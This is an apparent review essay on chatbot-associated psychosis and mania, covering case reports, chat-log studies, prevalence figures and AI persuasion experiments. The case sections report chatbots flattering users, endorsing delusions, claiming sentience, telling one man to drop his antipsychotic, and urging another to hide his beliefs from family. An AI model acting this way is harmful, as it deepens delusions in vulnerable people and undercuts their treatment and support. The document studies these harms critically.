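By 2025 journalists were describing people who used a chatbot in place of a trip sitter, the sober friend who stays with someone and helps if anything goes wrong. Others use one afterwards for what therapists call integration, making sense of the experience and deciding what to change because of it. One man who used ChatGPT this way appears among the case reports of delusions. These accounts show that people do this, but not how often or how it affects their beliefs.

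Chatbots appeal to people during a trip because they can calmly remind a frightened person within seconds that the drug will wear off. This reassurance doesn't require the person to change any beliefs. But a chatbot in a text conversation cannot see that someone has stopped drinking water or is climbing onto a balcony. If the conversation turns to what the experience means, the person receives the chatbot's replies at a time when, according to McGovern and colleagues, almost any idea can feel like a discovery.

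Integration usually takes place in the days and weeks for which the evidence is weakest. The user is sober by then and can weigh an answer, but may already be attached to an insight and want help developing it. The woman with the scar could ask a chatbot whether her mother really burned her. An honest answer would be that a vision cannot settle the question, and that a vivid memory of infancy is unlikely to be genuine. A sycophantic answer would treat the burn as a fact and discuss how it had shaped her life.

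## Case reports and chat logs of people who became deluded while using chatbots

In case reports, doctors describe individual patients, including people who were sleepless, manic or on drugs and were writing to a chatbot while their beliefs changed. The experiments on sleep, stress, drugs and psychedelics did not involve chatbots. Some case reports quote the conversations, so readers can see what the chatbot wrote and roughly when. Case reports can't show what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

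### A woman looking for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old American woman who worked in medicine. She had depression, anxiety and ADHD, for which she took 40 mg of methylphenidate a day and the antidepressant venlafaxine. She had never been psychotic or manic. She had worked with language models, the technology behind chatbots, and understood them well, but had never used a chatbot.

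She began using GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. Along with more ordinary requests, she asked whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was meant to find. She spent another sleepless night on the question, giving the chatbot more details about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy".

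ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she grew more convinced, it told her that she wasn't crazy and that a door was waiting for her to "knock again in the right rhythm". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast, believing that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Doctors stopped her methylphenidate, tapered her off venlafaxine and tried several antipsychotics. Her delusions cleared on one of them, cariprazine, and she went home after a week.

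She had already missed a night's sleep when she opened ChatGPT, so the chatbot did not cause the initial sleep loss. She also came up with the idea about her brother herself. ChatGPT supplied plausible technical detail. It also gave her accurate warnings, but then encouraged her a good deal.

After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. (According to the paper's abstract, she stopped the cariprazine herself.) She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and used it for a kind of therapy. It now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in touch with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. This time she spent three days in hospital.

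The two episodes are useful to compare because they happened to the same person. Both followed lost sleep, and she was taking methylphenidate and venlafaxine each time. Pierre and colleagues write that the delusions behind her second admission arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which suggests that she could become psychotic without it. But a relapse may be easier to trigger than a first episode, especially in someone who has just stopped an antipsychotic and already has a delusion to return to. Pierre and colleagues conclude from her chat logs that the chatbot helped form the delusions in the first episode.

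Prescription records give little reason to blame an ordinary dose of methylphenidate. Venlafaxine is at least as plausible a contributor, because antidepressants occasionally trigger mania in people prone to it and the doctors thought the patient might have bipolar disorder.

Pierre and colleagues suggest that better knowledge of AI might help prevent such cases. Jutla (2026), in *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, replies that this patient already had that knowledge and that companies design and market chatbots in ways that invite users to see a mind in them. The patient's case suggests that knowing how a language model works is not enough to protect someone who has been awake for two nights. However, a single case cannot show that such knowledge never helps.

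### A week of ChatGPT after psilocybin

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who was treated in London. At a recreational event he took a large dose of dried psilocybin mushrooms (about 10 grams), a liquid psilocybin preparation, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He wrote to GPT-4o at length for what he called "post-psychedelic integration", and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that someone should study it. His partner and a friend took him to hospital about a week after the event, when he was no longer intoxicated.

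He later gave the psychiatrists a transcript. When he asked whether he had completed life, ChatGPT replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked whether sharing his insights could make him a billionaire, it told him he had "a billion-pound brain". It also suggested ways to brand and promote his message. When he asked whether its answers were correct, it said they were correct for his situation and cited modern neuroscience in support.

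When he asked about mania, ChatGPT gave a more harmful answer. It explained that mania usually involves a loss of insight, and praised him for checking in and wanting care. This reasoning is poor because people who are becoming manic can be partly aware that something is wrong, and it treats a request for help as evidence that the person doesn't need any. ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and recommended supplements. He refused the drug and told the doctors that the chatbot's advice had influenced him.

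ChatGPT gave him some sound advice, telling him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it agreed only in the sense that his perception had changed. Shah and Morrin do not say whether he followed any of the cautious advice. If he acted only on the advice that suited him, he was responding selectively, as the indirect evidence on mania would lead us to expect. His own account also suggests this, since he recalls ignoring his family, friends and doctors while growing attached to the chatbot.

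Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of the episode. His refusal of olanzapine is better evidence of persuasion than his grandiose beliefs, because it was a specific decision and he gave the chatbot as a reason for it. But manic patients often refuse medication without a chatbot's advice. He also stopped taking olanzapine some weeks later, after he had recognized that the chatbot had amplified his ideas, so he may have had other reasons from the start.

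His recovery does not show the cause either, because several things changed at once. In hospital he got sleep and medication and was away from drugs, and his care plan barred him from ChatGPT. He later noticed that a different language model, given the same prompt, suggested that he speak to a doctor. This is a fair criticism of the reply he received, but a response to one prompt does not show how that model would have behaved over a week-long conversation.

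### Cases that remove one explanation at a time

A Danish man in his twenties became manic in 2025. He had taken no drugs apart from a little alcohol socially, and neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. He was under strain, with a master's thesis to finish and serious illness among his close relatives. About three months before he went to hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer made him feel understood, and he began using the chatbot much more.

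Over about four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT endorsed the belief and urged him to hide it from people who did not understand him, who were also the people most likely to correct him. He recovered without taking the antipsychotic he was prescribed, and seven months after leaving hospital he was well and working full time.

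Drugs cannot explain this case, and severe sleep loss probably cannot either, since his smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night, though his family noticed him sleeping less than usual on a trip eight weeks before his admission. He and his psychiatrists are convinced that the chatbot contributed. The timing is consistent with this, since he uploaded the diary before his family saw any change. But he was in his twenties, a common age for a first manic episode, and his sudden enthusiasm for a huge project of self-analysis could have been an early symptom.

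In another case, described in *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025), a 41-year-old man called the police from a hotel because he felt that unseen forces were targeting him. His father said he had been sleeping very little because he was working longer and longer hours with AI on what he called "quantum research". But he had previously become psychotic after taking cannabis and anabolic steroids, and tests indicated that he had used both again. Either drug could account for the paranoia. If he already believed he was pioneering a new science, that belief could also have kept him working through the night.

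Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl in London who had not slept for a week, had grandiose delusions, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had told her that a boy returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to it. But she also had a fever, probably from a virus, and had been drinking energy drinks. Her family had a history of mood disorder, and doctors diagnosed her with bipolar disorder after a depressive episode about two months later. The diagnosis suggests she might have become manic at some point anyway, though perhaps not at 13.

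Chatbots can also interfere with the treatment of patients with no reported sleep loss or drug use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. After his diagnosis, he started spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip his medication. His heavy use therefore did not start his psychosis, but it may have prolonged it. He improved after switching to monthly injections, cutting back on the chatbot and joining a support group.

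| Patient | Reported sleep | Drugs | Evidence of the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26 | 36-hour deficit, then another night awake | Methylphenidate, venlafaxine | Psychiatrists reviewed her logs |
| London man, 30s | About 5 hours in six nights | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol | Transcript of one discussion |
| Danish man, 20s | About 8 hours a night | Occasional alcohol | Psychiatrist read the full log months later |
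| Man, 41 | Very little, according to his father | Cannabis and hormones | His own and his father's accounts |
| Girl, 13 | None for a week | Energy drinks | Parents found the log |
| Man, 19 | No sleep loss reported | None reported, apart from his prescription | His own account to a support worker |

### How chatbot use and lost sleep can feed each other

These cases suggest a loop in which staying up late with a chatbot costs someone sleep, and the lost sleep changes their judgement or mood. This makes the conversation more absorbing, so they stay up even later the next night. If so, a state that seems to have made the person vulnerable to the chatbot is partly a result of using it. Caldwell and Ho suggest such a loop in the man with the quantum research. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use and disrupted sleep among the milder harms that may come before a serious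 deterioration.

Some steps in the loop have better support than others. The girl's recollection and the father's account are direct, if anecdotal, evidence that chatbot use can make people lose sleep. Experiments partly support the next step, since sleepless people picked up more misleading details and gave more weight to a mediocre adviser. The evidence that lost sleep then makes people use a chatbot more is the weakest, though this effect is plausible in mania, when people want to talk at hours when nobody else is awake.

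Most people get tired and fall asleep, which stops the loop. Stimulants and mania make tiredness less likely to stop it, and an example with invented figures shows why that would make the loop more dangerous. Suppose each hour of sleep lost on one night leads to another half hour lost on the next. One hour lost to a late shift then grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or two hours in all. If each lost hour led to another 0.9 hours, the total would be ten. If it led to a full hour or more, the losses would continue until something else stopped them, such as a worried relative stepping in.

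The loop also makes it harder to measure a chatbot's effect. Researchers comparing heavy and light users could statistically control for sleep loss, but if chatbot use had caused some of that loss, they would also remove part of the harm they wanted to measure. If they ignored sleep, they might blame the chatbot for the effects of insomnia that began on a night shift. They would need to know, for each night, whether the chatbot use or the sleep loss came first.

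*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that affected users and people close to them had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Sleep loss appeared in 15.7% of the reports and intensive chatbot use in 22.7%. The sleep figure is probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about sleep, so they mentioned it only if they thought to. The reports also do not show whether the sleep loss came before or after the heavy use.

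### The chat logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of messages between people and chatbots during such episodes. The researchers collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. Some responded to a survey, others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were difficult to process or showed no evidence of delusions. Of the messages whose model they could identify, 81% were from conversations with GPT-4o. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

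The researchers drew up 28 codes for features of a message, such as praise for the user or a claim to be conscious. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. To check the results, human raters judged 560 of these decisions, half of them chosen because the model had applied the code.

| What the message did | Average share of the chatbot's or user's messages | Sampled uses of the code that human raters confirmed |
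|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praised or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot summarised what the user had said | 36% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorsed a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The human checks suggest some of these rates are too high. Among 280 randomly chosen decisions, the model applied the code 49 times, while a majority of the human raters applied it only 25 times. The rate for grand significance is especially doubtful, and the human raters also often disagreed with each other about that code. The checks supported the rates for endorsing delusions and claiming sentience more strongly.

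Moore and colleagues report in their introduction that more than 80% of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy, but a figure in the paper gives the share as more than 70%. Both totals include plain summaries of what the user had said, which any good listener gives. The finding that chatbots endorsed delusions in more than a quarter of their messages is more troubling, even if the true rate is somewhat lower. But the researchers selected these users because they had been deluded and harmed, so the finding doesn't show how often chatbots endorse delusions in conversations in general.

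The study also found that conversations lasted more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at a similar point. Romantic messages could help start the loop with sleep, or people already awake at night may have been more inclined to send them. None of the 28 codes covered sleep, mood episodes or drug use. But eleven of the logs had timestamps, so researchers could check whether delusional content increased the day after a night without a break in messages.

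Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people in the same project to ask who was influencing whom. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and its influence then fades. A half-life gives the number of turns it takes for the influence to halve:

influence after n turns = initial influence × ½^(n ÷ half-life)

The results below are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The last column follows from the formula.

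| Direction of influence | Initial influence | Half-life in turns | Influence after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.55 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 |

The model fitted the logs much less well when it assumed that chatbots had no influence on users. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users cause sharp increases in delusional content, while chatbots influence users for longer and keep delusions going. But the chatbot's influence on the user exceeds the user's influence on the chatbot only once both have nearly disappeared, so the difference in duration is less impressive than it sounds. The more striking result is how long chatbots kept making delusional statements of their own. A user who briefly returned to ordinary conversation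 might soon receive another message about their destiny.

The analysis shows that a chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, but this does not prove that they influence the user. A user who is becoming manic may write increasingly delusional messages whatever the chatbot replies, and those messages may draw increasingly delusional replies. The replies would then predict the user's next messages because both reflect the user's changing state. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors could distort their results, and the logs include no measures of sleep, mood or drug use.

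*DelusionEval* (2026) tests current chatbots on transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and finds that the chatbots still show many of the behaviours seen in those transcripts. This suggests that the behaviours are not limited to one unusually flattering model.

### What case reports cannot settle

Most of the patients were in several unusual states at once. The London man had taken four drugs, had barely slept and was under stress from work, gambling debts and a bereavement. Some of these can cause psychosis or mania without a chatbot, as the early amphetamine experiments showed. But the chatbot may still have contributed, because several causes can each be necessary. For example, a person might have been euphoric and sleepless for a week anyway, but might have accepted medication on the first day without the chatbot's encouragement.

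A delusion's content is poor evidence of its cause. Pierre and colleagues note that delusions have long included the technology of their time. For decades, patients have believed that the radio or television was speaking to them, which doesn't mean the broadcasts made them ill. But a chatbot does answer the user, so what it wrote matters a great deal.

Records of those answers are often incomplete or missing. Caldwell and Ho mention no chat log. Shah and Morrin had a transcript of one discussion but point out that the man could have asked for a particular style of reply in another discussion. The Danish man mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at hospital, but nobody followed this up. His psychiatrist read the log only months later and then settled on a diagnosis of mania, because the log showed how grandiose he had been.

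Details also change when others retell a case. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* refers to "several sleepless days" before the American woman's first episode, which is vaguer than the case report. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) says she was re-exposed to stimulants before her psychosis began, but in the case report she restarted them before the relapse, a difference that matters when judging what stimulants contributed.

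Reviews can make the evidence look larger than it is. *Lost in Delusion* lists clinical reports next to press stories and allegations from a lawsuit. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* numbers its sources as cases, but "Case 21" is an expert commentary and "Case 22" is a review. The three studies that used material from the Human Line Project may also describe some of the same people.

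Journals and newspapers favour dramatic cases, and support groups attract people who feel harmed. The Danish case became known only because the man read a newspaper article about delusions and chatbots and contacted the journalist. Someone whose chatbot persuaded them to sleep and see a doctor would probably never appear in a case report. Clinicians may also miss many cases, so selection could make the problem look either bigger or smaller than it is. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found 28 cases among 215,712 patients, but it could count only those in which a clinician had written something about AI.

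More case reports of the same kind would not remove these problems. A more useful study would compare each patient's chatbot use and sleep in the days before an episode with their own in earlier, healthy months. Chat timestamps and smartwatches already record much of the necessary data. The study would still have to account for the possibility that a rising mood had caused both the late nights and the long conversations.

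## How common the problem is in hospital records, company figures and surveys

To estimate how often chatbot use goes wrong, researchers have to count the cases in a large group of people or conversations. Hospital researchers have done this with patient records, OpenAI and Anthropic with their users' conversations, and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander with a survey of blog readers. Their results range from 1 in 100,000 people a year to 1 in 300 conversations, mostly because they counted different things.

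### Psychosis linked to chatbots at an American hospital

After clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that they classed 28 of these patients (0.013%) as having AI psychosis, which they defined as psychosis linked with chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it.

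Of the patients with AI psychosis, 61% (17 people) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% (8 people) of those who had delusions about AI without evidence of using it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Her account fits Jaspers's description of the delusional atmosphere. But the gap could also arise because first episodes usually happen to young people, who probably use chatbots more, or because clinicians may ask more about a patient's recent life at a first episode than at later ones.

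The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the cases, was the subject of the delusion in 21%, and rarely set off new symptoms. Their rating scale has not been clinically validated, and the judgements depend on knowing the order of events. Someone whose first strange idea came up in a conversation with a chatbot may have had symptoms for weeks before a doctor asks about them, and the doctor may not be able to tell where the symptoms began.

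Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers note that this coincides with the model's documented sycophancy. The months after the release make up about 57% of the study period, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. However, chatbots had many more users by 2025 than in 2023, and press coverage of AI psychosis probably made clinicians more likely to ask about chatbot use. The timing therefore doesn't show how much of the increase, if any, came from the model's sycophancy.

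*What to make of AI psychosis* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis in the news, but it never came. This is compatible with Vanderbilt's rate, at which a psychiatrist with 500 patients would have about a 6% chance of finding even one case in more than three years.

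### Several kinds of harm in Danish records

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search in Denmark, led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. His team screened the electronic records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that they also searched for misspellings and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse in 38 of those patients.

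The most common problems involved delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. The researchers also found possible worsening of mania. They stress that the records do not prove that chatbots caused these problems. Other patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

The Danish count of 38 patients in 54,000 is about 1 in 1,400, more than five times Vanderbilt's rate of 1 in 7,700, but the Danish researchers counted more kinds of harm. Petrova gives the number of patients with worsened delusions as 11, or about 1 in 4,900, which is much closer to Vanderbilt's rate. Chance or differences in how the two teams searched could explain the remaining gap.

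Østergaard thinks there are many more cases than these, and the fact that few patients' notes mention a chatbot at all supports this. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveys suggest that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health, though there are few estimates for patients. If a quarter of the Danish patients had done so, that would be about 13,500 people, and clinicians would have recorded chatbot use for fewer than 1 in 100 of them. But clinicians are more likely to record use that worries them, so harm is probably less common among the unrecorded users than among the 126 whose use was recorded.

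*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, points out that some patients disclose that they use one but not what they have told it. Staff may also fail to follow up when a patient mentions a chatbot, as happened when the Danish man brought up ChatGPT on arriving at hospital.

### Signs of psychosis and mania among ChatGPT users

Company data include people who never see a psychiatrist. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside experts review its definitions, and estimated how often real conversations matched them. It calls this an initial analysis and warns that the figures may change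 materially as its methods and users change. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) note in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that the figures depend on OpenAI's own classifiers, the software that sorts the conversations.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people. At the worldwide rate of 26.6 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, 800 million people would have about 4,000 new cases a week. Most of the 560,000 are therefore probably people with a long-standing illness, people in a manic episode or false positives, such as someone writing a story about a paranoid character. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

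The estimate also includes people whose symptoms have nothing to do with ChatGPT. A man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years, asks for a recipe and mentions that people are persecuting him would count the same as a woman whose delusion began in the chat.

The yearly figure depends on how many people show signs in more than one week. If the same people showed signs every week, it would equal the weekly figure of 0.07%. If different people did so each week, it would reach 3.6%. OpenAI would have to follow individual users over time to find out which is closer to the truth.

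### Vulnerability in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values, which they call disempowerment. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. It also rated how vulnerable each user seemed:

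| Level | Condition of the user |
|---|---|
| None | Stable, with good judgement, adequate support and manageable stress |
| Mild | Under minor or moderate stress, but coping well and supported |
| Moderate | In acute distress, facing major disruption, or with impaired decision-making |
| Severe | Severely impaired, for example in an acute crisis or in danger |

About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability. The researchers classed 0.076% of conversations as a severe risk of distorted belief because Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. In 0.048%, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, judging by signs such as telling Claude "you've opened my eyes". Claude rarely invented the falsehood and more often validated something the user already believed. Most of these conversations became more extreme as they went on.

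At each higher level of user vulnerability, a larger share of conversations had at least a moderate risk of disempowerment, and more of those conversations showed signs of actual harm. Treating Claude as an authority and being emotionally attached to it were most strongly associated with these signs.

Two features of the method probably exaggerate the link with vulnerability. The same model judged both the user's condition and the harm from the same transcript, so a user's description of a conspiracy against them could raise both ratings. The method also compares users across topics that differ in risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, and distressed people presumably talk more about their relationships than about code. Comparing vulnerable and stable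 users within the same topic would give a fairer estimate.

The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because "mild" is within one level of every rating except "severe".

The scale suits acute stress much better than mania. Isolation, relationship crises and mental health problems such as depression and anxiety were the most common sources of vulnerability. Lost sleep and substance dependence appear in the summaries of severe cases, but alongside many other problems. A man on the second day of a manic episode, full of energy and surrounded by friends, might count as not vulnerable at all. Impaired decision-making should raise his rating, but the model would have to detect it in someone who writes that he has never felt better. The same applies to a user elated after taking a psychedelic.

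Asking users to rate conversations would not solve this. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorted belief received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief.

### A survey about friends and relatives

Alexander surveyed 4,156 readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2025 to get an independent estimate of how common AI psychosis is, and reported the results in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. Readers agreed to take part without knowing the subject, so those with a story to tell were not especially likely to respond. Alexander asked whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, counting family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends.

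About 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each reader had about 150 such people, for a total of 623,400 people and a rate of about 1 in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only about a year, Alexander treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

To test the method, Alexander also asked how many of these people had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% and 1.2%, close to the known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. This suggests that 150 is a reasonable guess, but it is much easier to know a friend's name than to know whether the friend has delusions.

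Readers described 60 cases clearly enough to classify, after Alexander had excluded six that did not seem psychotic:

| Person before and after using AI | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder | 19 |
| No known psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drug use | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and became eccentric but not clearly psychotic | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and became fully psychotic | 6 |

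Only the last six, a tenth of the total, fit the popular idea of a chatbot driving a healthy person mad. Alexander therefore put the strict rate at 1 in 100,000 people a year. Even this may be too high, because the survey recorded a risk factor only when a reader mentioned one, and readers may not know that a friend had been taking amphetamines or had stopped sleeping. It may also be too low, because readers may never hear about some friends' episodes.

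### Why the figures differ so much

| Source | What the researchers counted | Among whom | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Psychosis linked with chatbot use | Mental health patients over more than three years | 1 in 7,700 |
| Aarhus University | Any apparent harm to a patient's mental health | Psychiatric patients | 1 in 1,400 |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users in one week | 1 in 1,400 |
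| Sharma and colleagues | Severe risk of distorted belief | Conversations in one week | 1 in 1,300 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe vulnerability | Conversations in one week | 1 in 300 |
| Astral Codex Ten, loose definition | Cases that friends or family noticed | Readers' social circles over about a year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict definition | Full psychosis with no known risk factor | Readers' social circles over about a year | 1 in 100,000 |

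The three rates near 1 in 1,400 agree only by coincidence. The Danish researchers counted patients whom a chatbot seemed to have harmed, OpenAI counted users who seemed ill for any reason, and Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead someone. Counting conversations also gives extra weight to heavy users, since a person with thirty risky conversations in a week counts thirty times.

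The similarity between Vanderbilt's rate and the survey's loose estimate is more informative, because psychiatric patients should be at much higher risk than a random friend or colleague, and Vanderbilt's researchers had more than three years of records. If the survey is roughly right, clinicians missed or did not record most of the cases among their patients. The two figures do not show how many cases clinicians missed, however, because the survey's loose definition also includes people who only became eccentric, whom a hospital would not diagnose with psychosis.

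OpenAI's estimate is mainly useful for gauging how many people using ChatGPT at any time may be psychotic or manic, and the hospital studies for setting a minimum number of recognised cases. Neither measures the risk that a chatbot will make a particular user psychotic. Shah and Morrin, who treated the London man, call for long-term studies of whole populations to establish how often such harm occurs.

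### What these sources could show about the five states

Hospital records are the best place to study drugs and mania, because they often contain diagnoses, prescriptions and drug tests. Researchers could compare patients who have AI psychosis with other patients in a first episode, much as Moran's team did for amphetamine. Psychiatric News reports no such comparison from Vanderbilt, and no figures on sleep, drug use or mania. In Denmark, dated notes might show whether a patient's mania began before or after heavy chatbot use.

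Such comparisons would be reliable only if clinicians asked every patient about chatbots. Shah and Morrin recommend asking which chatbots patients use, how often and why, and how this affects their work and relationships. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* gives clinicians a more structured set of topics, including attachment to the AI system and contact with reality. Asking what time of night patients talk to chatbots would add some evidence about their sleep.

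Researchers could use message timestamps to study sleep more directly in the 19 users' chat logs, and companies could do the same for far more people. OpenAI could also count mania separately from psychosis. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not have detected a week of little sleep. They could, however, rate remarks such as "I haven't slept since Friday" and mentions of recent stimulant or psychedelic use separately from distress, though this would miss users who don't mention these things.

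A survey like Alexander's could ask whether the person had stopped sleeping, started taking a drug or come under severe stress before the trouble began. Friends would probably notice mania or sleeplessness more reliably than a new prescription or a psychedelic trip.

But counting how many affected people were in a given state would not be enough. Suppose 14 of Vanderbilt's 28 patients had slept badly before they became ill. Psychosis itself disturbs sleep, so half of all first-episode patients might have slept badly too, in which case poor sleep would not distinguish the chatbot cases from the rest. With so few patients, the true share could also be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

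## Experiments with AI persuaders and simulated vulnerable users

Researchers can measure a chatbot's influence by randomly assigning people to talk to a persuasive AI system or not. Three large studies have done this with about 94,000 people in total, but none of their main findings concerns the volunteers' sleep, stress, mood or drug use. Other researchers have simulated a user losing touch with reality, using a script or a second AI model instead of a volunteer.

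### How far AI moves ordinary volunteers

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. On average, the AI moved opinions 9.4 points further than the control condition did. The most persuasive combinations of model and instructions moved them 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

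The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. The same instruction made some models less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point on average. The personal details included age, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI, none of which is a temporary condition. We can therefore infer little from this result about how much more persuasive a model could be if it knew that someone had been awake for two nights.

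In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to compete with AI and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

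Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated with participants' feeling that the other party had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Exhausted people might be even worse at noticing false claims.

The effects faded substantially. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. However, these experiments involved one or a few conversations, and someone who returns to a chatbot every night gives it many chances to renew the effect.

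Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the listener changed AI's lead over human persuaders, and found that two reliably did. The lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue and among those who agreed less with the policy beforehand. But this comparison would miss a state that helped AI and human persuaders equally, because AI's lead would not change.

Averages can also hide a small group whose views moved much more than everyone else's. In a hypothetical study where 2% of participants moved 40 points and the rest moved 9, the average would be 9.6. The studies also removed people who failed a writing or engagement check, which may have excluded some of the most exhausted people.

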